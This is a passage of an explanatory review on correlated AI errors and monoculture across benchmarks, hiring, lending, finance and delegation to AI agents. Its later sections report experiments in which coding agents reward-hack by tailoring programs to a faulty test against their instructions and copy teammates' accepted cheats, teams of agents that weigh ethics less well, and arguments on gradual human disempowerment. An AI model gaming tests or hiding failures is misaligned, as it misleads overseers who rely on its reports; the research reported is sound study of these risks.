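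They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of shared errors look independent. Finding no excess correlation therefore does not prove that models are independent, and finding some under a very simple baseline does not prove that they share a flaw. They recommend that researchers choose a varied set of models, justify the baseline theoretically and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

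For HELM, they could not tell whether the models share errors only because some questions are hard, or whether the models are so alike that the method mistakes their common weaknesses for difficulty. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some real similarity remains. Its models formed two clusters that tended to match the models' developers and families, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects.

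This dispute weakens the claim that better models converge on the same mistakes. There is stronger evidence that models with a common origin share errors. That evidence is consistent with experiments showing that flaws can pass from base models to their derivatives.

### Experiments that change what models share

An experimenter can avoid much of the dispute over baselines by changing one shared component and keeping the test the same. Bommasani and colleagues trained several models on the same people's records and compared them with models trained on different records from the same population. In one test, one model predicted whether a borrower was a good risk and another predicted whether the loan was above a certain size.

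Models that shared training records generally failed on the same people more often, although error rates were nearly the same in both conditions. The difficulty of individual cases probably doesn't explain this, because only the overlap in training data changed. In some comparisons, the effect disappeared or reversed.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. The researchers made classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers trained only on those photographs failed together more than classifiers built on CLIP, a general image model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training may have kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

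The researchers also found that classifiers that left CLIP unchanged and added only a simple final step shared more failures than those that fine-tuned all its parameters. Companies that make only small additions to the same base model may therefore be more exposed to shared failures than companies that retrain it thoroughly.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person, leaving that person with no recourse. Even rewording the prompt produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

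### Forecasts of real events

Multiple-choice questions are unlike most of the work that companies give to AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) instead asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast.

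The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of firms, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, close to the 1.3 that Spiro reports. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the correlation.

The figure still exaggerates how alike the models are, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, each independently writing down probabilities of heads that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no information or bias, because both forecasts are likely to be too low whenever a coin lands heads.

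Human forecasters on the site did much better than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so bad luck cannot explain all of the models' errors. But people could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only the question and some background. Some of the shared error may be due to information that all three models lacked.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common weakness. The correlation does not include this bias, because it measures only how errors vary around their average. Someone who averaged the three forecasts would still expect too many events to happen.

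Spiro also looked for signs that people were adopting the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, human forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' forecasts after controlling for movement towards the correct outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence about whether people copy AI forecasts.

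### What would show correlated failure in deployment

Benchmarks can show that models share errors, but they can't show how often products in use fail on the same cases or what harm follows. To find out, an evaluator would need several products' answers to the same cases, the correct answers, and the name of each product's base model.

The most useful test would compare pairs of products that share a base model with pairs that do not. Suppose an evaluator gives the 10,000-question test described earlier to the twelve pharmacy assistants and to a group of assistants built on other models, all with the same 1% error rate. If their errors were independent, two assistants would share about one. Suppose instead that unrelated pairs share 15 errors and related pairs share 40. Hard questions might explain the 15, but they would not easily explain the 25 additional errors that related pairs share,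 because every assistant answered the same questions. The evaluator would still have to check whether the related assistants also shared a supplier or a drug database.

Updates to a shared model offer another test. If errors rose on the same day in products that received the update, but not in similar products without it, the update would be the likely cause. To run this test, companies would have to record which version of the model handled each case.

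To show harm, an evaluator would need to know whether a pharmacist noticed the wrong dose, whether the customer could get correct advice elsewhere, and how often staff at different pharmacies made the same mistake before they had AI assistants.

Kim and colleagues encourage leaderboards to use the answers they already collect to track correlations between models. Companies' records are harder to combine. Toups and colleagues point out that a company usually cannot see its competitors' decisions, so it may not know that every competitor has also failed the same customers. Giving every product the same test avoids this problem because it requires no customer records.

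## What happens when many institutions decide with similar models

Shared mistakes have less obvious effects in hiring than in the pharmacy example. A pharmacy can give the same advice to any number of customers, but each firm's hire changes which candidates are left for the others. Much of the research on monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, starts from this problem.

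### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains its assumptions. The candidates have a true order of merit, which the firms can only estimate. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from those left. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. The firms' own algorithms make independent errors.

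Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, two firms can each gain by switching from their own hiring algorithm to a slightly better shared one, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both switch, they hire weaker candidates on average than if neither had. This can happen however accurate the firms' own algorithms are.

Suppose candidates A, B and C would be worth $90,000, $30,000 and $0 to either firm. Each firm's own algorithm gives the true ranking 70% of the time and a random order otherwise. The shared algorithm gives the true ranking 75% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain.

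| | Rival uses its own algorithm | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | $55,600 | $54,700 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | $57,300 | $55,000 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the shared algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and gain $55,000 each, though they could have gained $55,600 each by keeping their own. The shared algorithm also raises A's chance of going without a job from 3% to 8%, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. With separate algorithms, the second firm often hires a good candidate whom the first one missed.

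The loss in this example is about 1%, and it occurs only if the shared algorithm gives the true ranking between about 74% and 78% of the time. If it is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own. If it is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing it. Hedden and Raghavan also call the general effect modest. They cite later work by Kleinberg and others showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach.

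### People rejected everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns the quality of the people hired. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman were more concerned about the people turned away. They argued that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious moral wrong. A firm that rejects people because of an irrelevant quirk in their CVs is foolish, but those people can apply elsewhere. But if every firm uses the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, that quirk can keep someone out of a whole field of work for no good reason. Rejection by every institution a person applies to is called systemic exclusion.

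Hedden and Raghavan mention a case from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on harmful algorithms. Kyle Behm applied for one job after another without success, then learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Creel argues in a later manuscript that people in this position can reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Creel favors having each firm add some randomness to its screening.

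Kim and colleagues estimated how common such exclusion might be, using the CV ratings from their study of correlated errors. In a simulated market, 20 firms advertised the same job, ranked the applicants with randomly chosen language models and interviewed the top quarter. If each firm had picked its quarter at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. With the language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, roughly the share that five or six firms choosing at random would have excluded. If all 20 firms had used one model, they would all have rejected the same 75% of applicants.

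Choosing the newest model from each AI company, or only models from one company, led to slightly more exclusion than choosing at random from all 20. Giving every firm the same model had a much larger effect.

The comparison with random choice makes the models' agreement look worse than it is. Twenty perfect recruiters would also all reject the same 75% of applicants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if some CVs are a poor fit. The share of well-qualified applicants whom every firm rejected would be a more informative figure.

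### Why the number of jobs matters

The interview simulation also leaves out what happens after the interviews. If 20 firms interview the same few people, most of those people can accept only one offer, so the other firms have to look further down their lists. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who both worked on the simulation, had made this point in 2024. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms fill them all, the same number of people end up without a job, whichever algorithms the firms use.

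Hedden and Raghavan base their reply to Creel and Hellman on this point, and illustrate it with two firms that each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways. Firm 1 hires first and takes the top candidate, then Firm 2 takes the runner-up. C misses out only when C comes last, which happens in two of the six rankings, or a third.

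If the firms have separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C can miss out in two ways:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six). This gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which gives another 6 pairs.

C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again a third.

A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the runner-up at Firm 1 is the top remaining candidate at Firm 2. Separate algorithms don't guarantee that a rejected candidate will be hired elsewhere. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both algorithms reverse their rankings the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is again left without a job.

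The two systems give C the same chance only because the example treats every ranking as equally likely. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if more is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts all the members of some group at the bottom, though not always the same group, a shared algorithm is certain to shut out one group, while separate algorithms might let in members of every group. If no algorithm is this biased, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but separate ones could still do so by chance. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic.

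They also consider whether separate algorithms are fairer because they give more people some chance of a job. They reply that fairness may require giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims. Even if fairness required chances in proportion to merit, giving everyone some chance might not come closest to that. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving each 50%. This argument is good if the algorithm ranks people by merit, but much weaker if a fault puts a strong candidate at the bottom, as may have happened to Behm.

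The reply defeats the claim that monoculture must leave more people out of work, but it is less successful against Creel and Hellman's moral complaint that one employer after another rejects a person for the same arbitrary reason. If the firms that rejected Behm had used different algorithms, he might have got a job and someone else might have missed out, but that person would not necessarily have been rejected everywhere for the same bad reason. Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that a fault in one shared algorithm may be easier to find and correct than discrimination produced by many algorithms together.

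Kim and colleagues also simulated 60 applicants competing for a fixed set of 30 jobs, one per firm. Applicants who found work did better when every firm used the same model, because a highly ranked applicant got many offers and could take the best one. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. This smaller gap could help people with little time or money to spend on applications.

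Employers did worse with one shared model, because it was less likely to find the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best with the newest models from five different companies. The errors of those models were more alike than those of models chosen at random from all 20, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

### Information that a shared algorithm can miss

Hedden and Raghavan take the informational objections to monoculture more seriously. One is that firms' different algorithms together provide more information about the candidates than any single algorithm. Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms with independent, equally accurate algorithms grows, the chance that they hire only the best candidates approaches 100%. The theorem requires very large errors to be rare. If they are common enough, hiring approaches random selection as the number of firms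 grows, because one firm's large overestimate can get almost any candidate a job.

The firms could also pool what they know. If their errors are independent and each firm's estimate of a candidate has a typical error of 0.5, the average of 25 firms' estimates has a typical error of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Hedden and Raghavan call a shared algorithm built this way an ensemble. In their simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. Firms with separate algorithms have the same total information as the ensemble, but each decision uses only one firm's share.

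This answers the objection in principle, but both the ensemble and the separate firms would do worse if their errors were correlated. By the formula for the effective number of firms, even a thousand algorithms are equivalent to at most two independent ones if r is 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles are practical. Someone would have to collect and maintain the data behind every algorithm, and combining the opinions of hiring managers would mean asking all of them about each candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation.

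The objection they find most compelling is about exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn how good they are. If the first few recruiters who see a good candidate's profile on a hiring platform happen to scroll past it, the platform may stop showing the profile and never learn that the candidate was good. If recruiters used several unconnected platforms, the candidate might get a better start on another one.

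Hedden and Raghavan modelled this as a series of people choosing between two options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. Each person picks the option that has done better in the results they can see. In a monoculture, everyone sees the same results. Otherwise, people belong to separate groups, and each group sees only its own results and a small initial sample. Hedden and Raghavan proved that over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to fail to identify the better option. If each of five fully independent groups had a 10% chance of giving up on that option too early, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000. The groups in the model share some early data, so their advantage over a monoculture is smaller.

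Hiring forces firms to explore to some extent, because they can't all employ the same favourite. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates and found that separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. An ensemble led to better hires than either, and by the end it had revealed about as much about which candidates were best as the separate algorithms had. A shared algorithm can also be designed to explore by giving a bonus to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a large American company in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimated quality. Companies might resist the cost of interviewing weaker-looking candidates, although large platforms such as Google and LinkedIn already experiment with their rankings.

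### Loans and benefits

The number of people left out stays the same only if institutions fill all their places. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is roughly like hiring in this respect, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The comparison seems doubtful, because a firm with a vacancy usually has to hire someone, while a bank that refuses a loan can buy government bonds instead of lending to another applicant.

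*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) treats a loan approval as a yes-or-no decision, so every bank can refuse the same person without anyone else getting the loan. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the banks use the same model, 1,000 people get no loan, compared with only 10 if the banks' errors are independent.

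Sharing a model can also prevent bad loans. Suppose each of three banks wrongly approves 10% of the applicants who will fail to repay. If such an applicant tries all three banks, the chance of getting a loan is 10% with a shared model and 27% with independent models (1 − 0.9³). Independent models help creditworthy applicants whom one bank misjudges, but they also help bad risks who keep applying.

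Decisions about who is eligible for a public benefit can be even less like hiring. If the law entitles everyone with a certain disability to a payment, claimants don't compete for places, and a wrongful refusal helps no other claimant. People with an unusual condition might be refused everywhere if every region used the same model. The hiring argument applies better to benefits such as public housing, where a refusal may free a home for the next person on the list.

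Cohen and colleagues ask whether lenders that train their models on the same data set can avoid all misjudging the same person. That depends on why the models err. If an error comes from randomness in training, retraining may correct it. For example, if each training run has an independent 20% chance of producing a model that misjudges an applicant, the chance that three runs all do so is 0.8%.

Retraining doesn't help if the shared data contain no one like the applicant. Suppose one creditworthy borrower in 1,000 has an unusual income pattern. A sample of 1,000 borrowers has about a 37% chance of including no one with that pattern, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 5,000. If the sample includes no one with the pattern, every model trained on it might reject people who have it. Buying several of these models would not protect those borrowers, even if the models disagreed about most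 other applicants.

### How similar financial models could cause losses to spread

Lending decisions can also affect one another over time. The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that shared weaknesses in AI models could lead firms to misprice and misallocate credit, and could leave some households or businesses without services.

Suppose several banks use models trained mostly on data from years of low interest rates, and all the models underestimate how often restaurants default when rates rise. The banks lend restaurants too much at interest rates that are too low. When defaults increase, all the banks discover the problem at about the same time and stop lending to restaurants. Even financially sound restaurants can't renew their loans, and some close. If only one bank had made the mistake, other banks could have lent to its sound customers.

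When funds trade using similar models, losses can spread through prices. If the models respond to news in the same way, many funds may sell the same asset at once and push its price down. Funds that bought the asset with borrowed money may then have to sell as well.

Suppose each fund holds £100 million of a bond, bought with £20 million of its own money and £80 million of debt. Its lenders don't allow it to hold bonds worth more than five times its own money. If the price falls by 1%, the fund loses £1 million and has £19 million left, enough to support £95 million of bonds. It still holds £99 million, so it must sell £4 million. If every £500 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%, the effect depends on how many funds hold the bond:

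| Funds holding the bond | First forced sales | Further fall from those sales | Total fall after all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £100 million | 0.2% | 1.25% |
| 50 | £200 million | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | £400 million | 0.8% | 5% |

Each further fall causes more forced sales. If g is the further fall caused by a 1% fall, in percentage points, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

The formula ignores the small reduction in each fund's holdings as it sells. At 125 funds, g reaches 1, and each round of sales causes a fall as large as the last until other investors start to buy.

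If 100 funds with different models were divided equally among four unrelated bonds, a 1% fall in one bond's price would grow to 1.25%. If similar models led all 100 to buy the same bond, the same fall would grow to 5%. But investors with different models would have a strong reason to buy when the funds were forced to sell at low prices, which would limit the fall.

### What central banks have observed

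Hedge funds sold UK government bonds in a similar way in 2026, although AI was not necessarily involved. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the funds reduced positions that many of them shared, both before and after war broke out in the Middle East in late February. By mid-April, their net borrowing against these bonds had fallen by about 40% from £100 billion in December. Their sales amplified some movements in bond yields, but the market continued to function, and some hedge funds bought bonds during the same period.

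In the autumn of 2022, pension funds and insurers sold only about half as much before the Bank intervened, yet they caused serious dysfunction in the market. Most of those sales took place in one week, whereas the hedge funds spread theirs over a month. The speed of selling therefore seems to matter a great deal, along with how many investors hold the same assets. If AI systems led firms to react faster and more similarly, the market might not be able to absorb the volume of sales it absorbed in 2026.

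According to the Bank of England, trading firms so far use their more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, not for fully autonomous trading. These systems' behavior is hard to predict, and they are hard to test for fast-changing markets. The Bank expects that firms may rely on the systems more directly if the systems start to outperform older models, which could make trading more correlated. The bond sales are not evidence that this has already happened.

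Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in September that most of these systems had limited autonomy, but that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

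Weistroffer (2026) examined the consequences in a November paper for the ECB, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It warns that firms could face common risks even when they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on a few companies for models and cloud services. Firms may also lend to or invest in businesses that AI is changing. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

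Banks that rely on the same provider don't necessarily make the same loans or sell the same bonds. To find out whether their decisions are becoming more alike, supervisors would need to compare what the banks decide in similar cases.

### Cyber risk is a separate problem

In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that frontier AI models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated (ESRB, 2026). In June, it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), evidence that the models can carry out full-scale attacks on their own prompted the ESRB to issue the warning, and this is the kind of danger compute thresholds are meant to catch.

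The Bank of England's July report sets out three possible outcomes for cyber risk, without forecasting which will happen. In the best, defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can use them, although constant updates cause some disruption. In a less favourable one, large firms protect themselves well, but attacks on shared suppliers or common software disrupt several institutions at once. In the worst, unfixed weaknesses accumulate quickly and make a system-wide attack more likely.

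The risk in the second scenario comes from shared software and suppliers, regardless of which models the banks use to make decisions. The cyber warnings are therefore weak evidence that AI models will cause banks to herd.

### Simulated investors

There is little direct evidence of AI herding, so central banks have turned to simulations. In a letter to Parliament published in April 2026, the Bank of England rejected criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was testing for herding by AI agents, among other things. One of its projects, with the Bank for International Settlements and others, aims to observe how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

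*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of AI in a simulation for the ECB. Q-learning programs learned by trial and error which actions brought the highest reward, while language models reasoned from a description of the situation. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, all rushing to withdraw their money and leaving themselves worse off. The language models were less prone to runs, but their decisions varied and were hard to predict.

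Investors who use the same language model therefore won't necessarily act alike, because different copies may form different expectations about what other investors will do. In a real market, though, outside influences could make their decisions more similar. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, have described a scenario in which amateur investors ask AI tools for trading strategies and follow them without much thought. Their trades could become correlated, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*. The danger would be greater if many investors asked similar questions after the same news.

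The simulation also shows that herding does not require large models. Compute thresholds leave out narrow systems such as simple Q-learning programs, yet these programs were more prone to runs.

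## Handing large numbers of decisions to AI agents

Delegation, or letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, can create a dependence that nobody chose. An insurer that gives an AI agent a few hundred claims can easily take the work back, but if the agent has settled every small claim for years, the staff who used to do it may have left. Large numbers of agents also affect one another, and testing a single agent would miss the resulting failures.

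### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each decide 100 small claims a day. It buys an agent that reads each claim and proposes a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three sizes of an OpenAI model, launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At those prices, a claim with 5,000 tokens of documents and a 500-token decision costs 0.8 cents, and all 10,000 claims cost $80 a day.

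At first, clerks check every decision. Checking is quicker than deciding, so each clerk gets through 500 claims a day and the insurer needs only 20 clerks. If the agent errs once in 500 claims, each clerk finds one mistake a day. The insurer decides that this is a poor use of their time and checks only one claim in ten, which takes two clerks. Two years later, it discovers that the agent has been misreading a new type of policy. If it switches the agent off, the two clerks can decide 200 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 9,800 a day. If hiring and training new staff takes 60 working days, 588,000 claims will be waiting when they start, so the insurer may well prefer to keep the faulty agent running.

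Every step in this example saved money, and the agent may have made fewer mistakes than the clerks. The example doesn't show how often real companies end up in this position, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

It is plausible that businesses will hand large numbers of decisions to AI agents. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* markets Luna to businesses for high-volume work and multi-step tasks. Cheap models can also take on harder decisions if they use more compute when they run. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini in this way.

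There is some evidence from medicine that people check poorly once they have a machine's opinion. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

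Skills may decline too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The insurer's concern is whether anyone can still notice a bad decision and do the work if the agent stops.

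### How much people delegate

The available figures mostly count what AI produces. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a February 2026 projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year. That projection doesn't measure how many of those changes a programmer would read before accepting them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that researchers need to find where delegation occurs rather than assume it.

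Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort someone's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on the person's own values. In one pattern, people asked Claude to write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, then apparently sent the messages unchanged. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

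Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the mix of those users may have changed. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than average, so a company that trains its assistant on user approval might encourage the behaviour. The study measured the potential for harm in private conversations, so it cannot show how much authority companies or governments have handed to AI.

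For the insurer, useful figures would be the share of claims the agent settles without a check and the number of days the remaining staff could cope without the agent. Token and user counts do not provide these figures.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning from one company to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power.

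People influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from doing the work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does most of the work, that influence disappears, and the other kind probably weakens too. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

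Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI agents. A firm that insists on human review is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, so it must copy the rival or lose business. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. AI may also act on an institution's existing incentives more effectively than people did, including those that harm the public.

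The effects can reinforce one another. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages shrink, people's purchases have less effect on what companies produce. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics, and a government that taxes those profits instead of wages depends less on its citizens. People could end up living comfortably but deciding very little. In the worst case, they could be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

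The later steps require AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, and an agent that settles small claims is not that capable. But competitive pressure applies to any decision that a model can make more cheaply than a person. No step requires any single model to be dangerous on its own, so a regulator could test every model and find nothing wrong while the process continued. Kulveit and colleagues support these steps with history and economic reasoning. The studies of doctors and of Claude's users are relevant only to the first step, how individuals behave when they have AI help.

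### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies, land and machines. Income from AI's work would go to those owners, and governments could tax it. On this view, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful, which is a different danger from humanity as a whole losing control. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition strip them of power, because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate.

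One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Another is that people can keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. These replies make the argument more plausible, but they don't show that the loss of human influence would be total. For most people, though, it would matter little whether they had lost their influence to machines or to a few thousand shareholders.

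Davidson also objects that if AI systems really do serve people's interests, refusing to let them decide could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Davidson's other objection is that a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond. The insurer's backlog suggests a limit to this, since a problem that develops over years can still be hard to reverse in a month if the people who could have done the work have left.

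Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the history of technology is full of reversals. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken that resistance.

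*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules, and they are disempowered only if they lose those ways permanently. By this standard, the insurer has a serious business problem but is not disempowered, because it can still hire clerks to replace the agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

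The insurer's agent works alone, but many agents now read one another's work. Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the effects of these interactions by examining a single model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program give the wrong answer that the test expected.

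Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a file showing each teammate's last program and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw a cheating program that the check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating can therefore be common in teams even if single agents rarely cheat. If each of 16 agents had an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 69% of teams, and if an automatic check accepted the result, the other agents could start cheating too. In Vaid's teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty, apparently because their instructions included a statement that code passing the tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

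Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed cheat cheated themselves. The file may have both shown them how to pass and suggested that cheating was allowed. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating. Once the cheat had passed the check, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

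Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. But when the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Four-fifths of the agents ran on Luna. Its low price makes it a natural choice for routine work, but a low price does not show how much compute was used to train it. Vaid also tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which fall well below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Both cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but they gave only single replies and did not work through the task with tools, so it is only an inference that cheating would spread through a network of such models.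 Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

When Nagaraj and Lee modelled the harm from a fleet of agents, they had to assume that agents copy their peers. Vaid's results support that assumption for one kind of task, where honest work could never pass. Agents have less to gain from copying a teammate's cheating when the problem can be solved honestly.

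### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

A team of agents can also behave less ethically than a single agent even when no member breaks a rule. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that across 12 tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then investigated why.

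In one task, agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average cost to $1,445.

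Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. For sepsis, the table shows how the team differed from the single agent in the share of cases caught. In the second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, and the table shows the difference in the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

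| Claude model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

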